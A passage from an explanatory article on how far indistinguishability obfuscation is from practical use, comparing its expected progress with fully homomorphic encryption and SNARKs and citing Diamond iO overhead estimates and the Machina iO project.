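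The security researcher Bruce Schneier suggested in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) that iO might follow the same course and become useful in twenty or thirty years. Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, replied in the comments that FHE's gains had taken only a decade and that obfuscation could probably progress similarly. Buterin similarly compares iO to SNARKs, which he says were at this stage around 2010.

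There are good reasons to expect large improvements. Much of FHE's progress came from better algorithms, and iO has already had one such advance, when Diamond iO replaced recursive encryption with matrix products. Lattice-based iO can also use the software and chips that companies are developing for FHE. The only proven lower bound on iO's overhead is a few per cent.

But iO needs a much larger speed-up. Even under a very generous assumption, the 2026 estimate for Diamond iO implies a running time of at least 10^24 seconds. Reducing that to one day requires a speed-up of about 10^19, roughly equal to repeating FHE's whole improvement three times. At FHE's pace, this would take about 40 years.

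By 2011 researchers could base FHE on standard lattice assumptions, so they could concentrate on making it faster. Lattice-based iO still depends on assumptions that researchers keep breaking and repairing, and each repair can change the design that engineers are trying to optimise.

FHE was useful for small computations long before it could handle a neural network, which gave companies a reason to invest in it. An obfuscator for programs with only a few input bits has no such use, since publishing a truth table hides the program's workings better. The Machina iO team hopes to produce useful tools along the way, such as functional encryption, but its 2025 proposal had funding for only two full-time researchers.

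Current designs also run FHE inside or outside the obfuscated program, so they cannot be faster than the FHE they use. After 17 years of work, FHE is still too slow for large language models.
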